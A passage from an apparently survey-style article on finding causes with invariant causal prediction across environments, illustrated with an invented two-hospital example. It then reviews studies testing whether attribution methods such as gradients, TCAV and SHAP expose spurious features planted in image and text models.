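| W | 0.5W, error 1.5 | 0, error 3 | rejected |
| S | S, error 1 | S, error 1 | passes |
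| S and W | S, error 1 | S, error 1 | passes |

Severity is the only feature shared by the two sets that passed, so the method classifies it as a cause. A test of predictive gain that used only hospital A's data and left out severity would have selected W.

If severity had the same variance in both hospitals, the forecast with no features would have an error of 2 in each. The empty set would then pass, and since it shares no features with any other set, the method would report nothing. The method needs environments in which the causes differ, so it can never report a feature from a single environment.

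The method's main advantage is its guarantee that, if the tests in step 3 wrongly reject the set of direct causes at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95%, every reported feature is a direct cause. This holds because the reported features are those common to every set that passed, so when the set of direct causes passes, it must contain all of them. The method does not assume faithfulness, and the researcher does not need to know what changed between environments, as long as the target's own mechanism stayed the same.

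The guarantee doesn't limit how many causes the method can miss. Peters and colleagues proved that the method can find all the causes in linear systems with normally distributed noise if, for example, each feature has been set to an unusual value in some environment. In 100 simulated settings, its rate of false reports stayed at or below about 5%, while every other method reached 40% or more in some settings. But it was best at finding the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method that exploits noise that is not normally distributed.

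They also tested it on yeast, using the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated the normal samples as one environment and the altered strains as another. To check whether one gene affected another, they looked at the strain that lacked the first gene, after leaving that strain out of the analysis. Of the eight reported effects that they could check, six were correct. About 9% of random guesses would have been correct, and the rival methods each got at most two of their own top eight right. This is good evidence because it comes from interventions, though eight is a small number and a looser setting gave nine correct out of 21.

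Another example used records of 4,739 American school pupils to find causes of completing a university degree. One environment contained pupils who lived within ten miles of a four-year college, and the other contained the rest. The 13 attributes formed 8,192 possible sets, of which 1,565 passed. The method selected two attributes as causes, the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a degree. Nobody could check this result by intervening. It would be unreliable if, for example, parents who value education choose to live near colleges, because their attitude could also affect whether their children finish a degree.

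### When the stable relation is not causal

Hidden confounders can make the method miss a real cause. Suppose that severity is again unrecorded but that each test does lengthen the stay by a day, so that R = W + S + e₂. In hospital A, where sicker patients get more tests, the best forecast is 1.5W, because W also carries information about severity. Under hospital B's routine, the best forecast is W. The coefficient changes even though the effect of a test does not, so the method rejects the true cause. It also rejects the empty set, because R varies more in hospital A, so it reports no causes. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) describes the same problem for hidden confounders in general.

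The method can also report a false cause, which is worse. Suppose instead that tests have no effect, but doctors in both hospitals order them strictly according to severity, so that W = S. Hospital B's patients again vary more. The best forecast in both hospitals is W, with an error of 1. Without W, the error is 3 in hospital B and 2 in the other hospital. The method will therefore wrongly report W as a cause. The mathematical guarantee still holds, because it covers any set of features with a stable relation to the target, but that set consists of the direct causes only if there are no hidden confounders of this kind.

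Adding more hospitals with the same habits would not help, because a spurious relation can be as stable as a real one. This problem led Zhang and colleagues to develop GRACE.

Peters and colleagues suggested a version that allows for some hidden confounders. They look for a number c such that R − cW has the same distribution in every hospital, rather than fitting the best forecast in each one. In the example where each test adds a day, only c = 1 works, since R − W equals S + e₂ in both hospitals. The method finds the correct effect even though severity is hidden. With many features, however, trying all combinations of coefficients takes too long.

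This version also requires that the hidden confounder has the same distribution in every environment. In the earlier case, tests have no effect, hospital A's doctors order more of them for sicker patients, and hospital B uses its routine. If severity has variance 1 in A and 2 in B, only c = −0.5 gives R − cW the same variance in both hospitals, 3.5. The method would then estimate that every extra test shortens the stay by half a day.

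### Later versions

Several successors handle hidden confounders by assuming that environments change the system only in certain ways. The 2015 method backShift assumes that each environment adds independent disturbances to the features but leaves their effects and the hidden confounding unchanged. The survey *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that, under these assumptions, subtracting one environment's covariances from another's removes the part due to confounding. The remaining differences can identify the causal effects if the disturbances vary enough between environments.

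The causal Dantzig (2019) makes a similar assumption and gives a direct formula for the effects. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) describes this assumption as more restrictive than the original method's. It also reports that a 2023 extension added instrumental variables, which affect the target only through the features, much as the dam's releases would affect the second stream only through a channel.

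*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (October 2026) measures stability differently, by checking whether the average product of each feature and the causal equation's error is the same in every environment. Suppose hospital B had kept its doctors' habits but added a random number of tests for each patient, raising the variance of W from 2 to 3. For an assumed effect c, the average of W(R − cW) would be 1 − 2c in hospital A and 1 − 3c in hospital B. These are equal only if c = 0, so the method would correctly find that tests have no effect. Under the fixed routine, the averages would be 1 − 2c in hospital A and −2c in hospital B, which are never equal, because the routine also removed the link between severity and tests.

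*Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) takes a Bayesian approach, estimating a probability distribution for each causal coefficient that a researcher can use to judge whether the coefficient is zero. The paper used this method to select causes of body mass index in a clinical study. Joint Causal Inference (2020) adds the environments to the causal graph as variables, so that a search algorithm can also learn which mechanisms the environments changed.

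According to the October 2026 survey, the original method still controls false reports, but it may find few or no causes when the environments vary too little. Its successors can find causes that it would miss, but they require assumptions about what stayed the same between environments. A hospital analyst comparing two sites would have to know whether they differ only in how doctors order tests or also in how sick the patients are, and the records of tests and stays may not show which.

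## Do attribution scores expose spurious features in practice?

Some spurious features are easier to recognise than the number of tests. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care in which a priest's visit strongly predicted that the patient would soon die. Doctors would know without an experiment that the visits did not cause the deaths. If attribution scores reliably highlighted such features, a doctor could spot the problem before the model was in use.

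Successes like this do not show how often attribution scores miss spurious features, because nobody can count the ones that went unnoticed. Researchers therefore add a spurious signal that predicts the label to the training data, train a model, and confirm that adding or removing the signal changes the model's output. Then they check whether an explanation method, or a person using it, finds the signal.

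### Hospital tags and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used three image collections in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their models estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays (12,282 training images), graded arthritis from knee X-rays (5,778 training images), and distinguished ten dog breeds. The researchers added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to one class in each collection.

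To test whether a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model spurious if more than 85% of these images moved to the signal's class, and normal if fewer than 10% moved for every class and all three signals.

They tested three kinds of explanation:

- Attribution maps score every pixel. The four methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative values on its way back through the network).
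- TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept, such as the wrist or the tag, that the user defines with example images.
- Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affected the model's error on a given test image.

The researchers compared attribution maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1. They treated scores of 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for bone age.

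- *Known signal* compares a spurious model's map of a marked image with an ideal map that highlights only the signal, so higher is better.
- *Unknown signal* compares spurious and normal models' maps of unmarked images. Lower is better, because an auditor can only notice a problem if the maps differ.
- *False alarm* compares the two kinds of model on marked images. Lower is better here too, because similar maps would make a normal model look spurious.

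| Method | Known: tag | Known: blur | Unknown: tag | Unknown: blur | False alarm: tag | False alarm: blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

The maps showed the tag fairly well but not the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag even when the model ignored it. For the dog photographs, plain gradient maps were closer to the ideal map when the model ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on the tag (0.71).

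Adebayo and colleagues concluded that attribution maps reveal a signal only if the user already suspects it. For the tag, the table clearly supports this only for guided backpropagation. The other three methods scored 0.35–0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the maps of spurious and normal models did differ. But two normal models might differ just as much from each other, and the measure has no baseline for that difference.

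TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. Other concepts, such as the wrist, had similar scores in spurious and normal models, so a user who did not think to test for the tag would have had no warning. Automatic concept discovery, which cuts images into segments, isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

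When a model relied on the spurious mark, influence functions ranked more marked training images at the top for a marked test image. But the top images also came from the correct class more often, which could give a user false confidence in the model.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend using a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median answers.

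| Explanation | No warning: normal model | No warning: spurious model | Warning: normal model | Warning: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. SmoothGrad and TCAV seemed to raise some doubt even without a warning, since the spurious model's median rating was one point below the normal model's. But a neutral rating of 3 would not necessarily stop a hospital from using a faulty model.

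### Replacing the user with a classifier

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), arguing that the similarity measures were hard to interpret. In their toy task with hearts and ovals, a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known signals, almost as high as the perfect heatmap's 1.

The researchers proposed training a classifier to do the auditor's job. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier to distinguish the two kinds using explanations of 70 models of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. The classifier's test accuracy is the explanation method's score, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

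The images came from two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The signals were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image.

| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
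| Concept extraction | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Every score is above 0.5. On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate with integrated gradients maps, even when the image contained no signal and was not from the class the signal marked. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would have helped a person.

This verdict is more favourable mainly because the test was different. The classifier was trained on explanations from 140 models, each labelled as relying on the signal or not. An auditor who doesn't know what the signal is has no such examples, so the signal in this test was not really unknown. The classifier may also have detected some effect of training on altered images other than reliance on the signal. The results show that explanations can contain information about a spurious signal, though the earlier study showed that people often fail to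 extract it.

### When the map highlights a watermark

A more recent experiment casts doubt on the maps even when the signal is plainly visible. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a translucent watermark over part of the picture. In a second version, half of each had the watermark, and in a third, none did.

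The networks trained on the first version used the watermark as a shortcut. They ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time on similar data, but only 79% when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The networks trained on the second version scored 89% on both kinds of data.

The researchers then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP. When an image had a watermark, the methods gave pixels in that area about twice the average importance, whichever version of the data the network was trained on. The presence of a watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in these scores, while the version of the training data explained only 2–3%. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network.

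Brightness was part of the reason. When the researchers reversed the colour encoding, so that larger numbers meant darker pixels, some of the methods gave the watermark less importance. Integrated gradients is sensitive to the encoding because its formula multiplies the average gradient by the input's distance from the baseline. If the baseline is black and larger numbers mean brighter pixels, a bright watermark gets a large multiplier.

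In a famous 2019 study, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used an attribution method to show that a classifier of horses and cars was responding to a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues tested the same method with the same settings, and it highlighted watermarks even for networks trained on images without them. A highlighted watermark is therefore a good reason to remove the watermark and run the model again, but it is weak evidence that the model learned to use it as a shortcut.

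Some of these extra highlights correctly show what the model depends on. Networks trained without watermarks scored 85% instead of 90% on images where most dogs had a watermark, so the watermark must have affected their outputs. Clark and colleagues were asking whether scores identify features that carry information about the target, rather than features the model depends on.

A feature can be useless for prediction on its own and still be important to a good model. Suppose one sensor on a patient's skin measures fever (T) plus the heat of the room (N), so x₁ = T + N, and a second sensor measures only the room, so x₂ = N. The best model of fever is x₁ − x₂, which equals T. Room heat is unrelated to fever, so x₂ alone can't predict it, but raising x₂ by one lowers the model's output by one.

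Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, treat high scores for suppressors as false positives and offer a method that reduces them. Lowering these scores makes sense for a scientist looking for signs of fever, but an auditor who wants to know what the model depends on should keep them, because the model would fail if the second sensor broke.

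### Why scores miss a signal

Attribution scores for an image can miss a spurious feature that is absent from that image. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch that the researchers had planted in the training images. It then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method, could not reveal the reason from one of these misclassified images. A method that traced the prediction back to regions of the training images found the patch.

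Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users to explain an image that contains the suspected signal, and the score of the class that the signal indicates. Users can follow this advice only if they already suspect a particular signal. *Mask of Truth* similarly notes that techniques for detecting such biases in medical images often cover a single type of bias and require knowing about it beforehand.

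Scores based on prediction error, such as CXPlain's, can also miss a signal the model depends on, because they measure how much an input improves accuracy rather than how much it affects the model's answers. At a new hospital where the tag is unrelated to age, removing the tag could change many of the model's answers without making them less accurate on average.

### Planted cues in text

In text, researchers can easily check a word's effect by planting it and later swapping it for another. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews. They inserted one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. Altering only 0.3% of the training reviews was enough to teach the model a strong shortcut. Putting the "negative" actor into positive reviews cut accuracy from 84% to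 54%, and putting the "positive" actor into negative reviews cut it from 70% to 33%.

They then tested whether attribution scores could distinguish the planted "negative" name from random names in 1,000 positive reviews. LIME, which removes words and records how the output changes, did this better than integrated gradients. This favours removal over gradients, but it is weak evidence about scores like CXPlain's, because LIME does not use the prediction error. The researchers' own method, which takes its scores from parts of the network called attention heads, separated the names about as well as LIME and gave a clearer gap between typical scores. It needed one run of the model per review, compared with LIME's 3,000. When they switched off the attention heads it had identified, the average loss of accuracy from misleading names fell from 30 percentage points to 6.

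Results from October 2026 are more mixed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method to score components of a language model's internal activity, which a tool called a sparse autoencoder had separated. It then compared the scores with the effects of changing the components directly. Most associations between scores and effects were not significant after statistical correction. Methods that agreed with one another were not more likely to agree with the interventions, so an auditor gains little by checking one method against another. The scores did well above chance at locating sentiment that the researchers had inserted, but they could not locate deletions because a deleted word, like the missing patch on the sheep, leaves nothing in the text to score.

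*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) tested prompts with an added suggestion that the author was in the wrong. The suggestion noticeably changed two models' answers, though their explicit acknowledgement of it was limited. The tokens with the highest attribution scores were mostly spaces, punctuation and words from the question. In one example, intervening at a high-scoring filler token did shift the model's answers, so a score can be accurate about the model but of little use to a reader, who might dismiss it as noise.

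Planted cues may also be easier to find than the causes of ordinary behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in models' answers to real users' prompts. They edited the prompts and sampled 30 answers to each version. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

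The researchers gave another model the original conversation and asked it to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Three tools that describe a model's internal activity did not improve the second model's predictions, although similar tools had helped in earlier tests with behaviour planted by training. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but one tool's outputs explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. These tools do not produce attribution scores, but the contrast is a reason not to judge any explanation method only by planted signals.

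### Using scores to choose experiments

If a high score is only a lead, the next step is to test it. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses attribution to choose which parts of a text to alter, then checks how the model behaves on the altered text. The failures it found included over-reliance on names and topical keywords.

An auditor can also search the data for possible spurious features without using attribution scores. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose superficial patterns in training texts, each written as a short test that a computer can run. They kept the patterns that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data. They then had a language model rewrite texts to remove each pattern without changing the meaning, and measured how the classifier's output changed.

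One of their tasks was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but this doesn't show that a classifier uses the word. The edits confirmed that the language model BERT relied on nine of ten patterns in the data and that its relative RoBERTa relied on six. The data were the same for both models, so an audit of the data alone would have missed this difference. For a sentiment task, the edits confirmed no such reliance.

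These counts overstate the evidence for individual patterns. When a text contained several patterns, the rewriting model tried by default to remove them together, so part of the effect credited to one pattern may have come from another.

Images and sounds are harder to edit cleanly. *RoentMod* describes a system that adds signs of a disease to real chest X-rays to test whether a model's predictions of other diseases change too. Its developers discarded altered images that looked unrealistic or showed an unintended disease. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a model's attribution maps with those of a model trained to recognise a sensitive attribute. This method can show where in the image a shortcut lies, but the user has to name the attribute first.

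### Who decides that a feature is spurious?

In all of these experiments, the researchers know the planted signal is spurious because they planted it, not because of its attribution score. In ordinary use, a person has to judge whether a feature is spurious. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, use AI models to describe the sounds behind a classifier's decisions and list the concepts that recur, but leave people to audit the list. In a user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants saw the concepts an image classifier relied on and had to mark those that "seem irrelevant or non-causal for the prediction".

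Explanations do not always help people with such judgements. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own and 87.7% accurate with an AI's predictions. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised accuracy to 88.5%, not a significant improvement. The test measured diagnosis rather than the detection of spurious features, but it gives little reason to expect maps to help doctors catch a model's mistakes.

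Even an expert who reads the scores correctly may not know enough to tell whether a feature is spurious. A radiologist can easily tell that a hospital's tag has nothing to do with a child's bone age. But in the two invented hospitals, tests get the same score whether or not they lengthen stays, so a doctor could find either explanation plausible and would need more data to decide between them.
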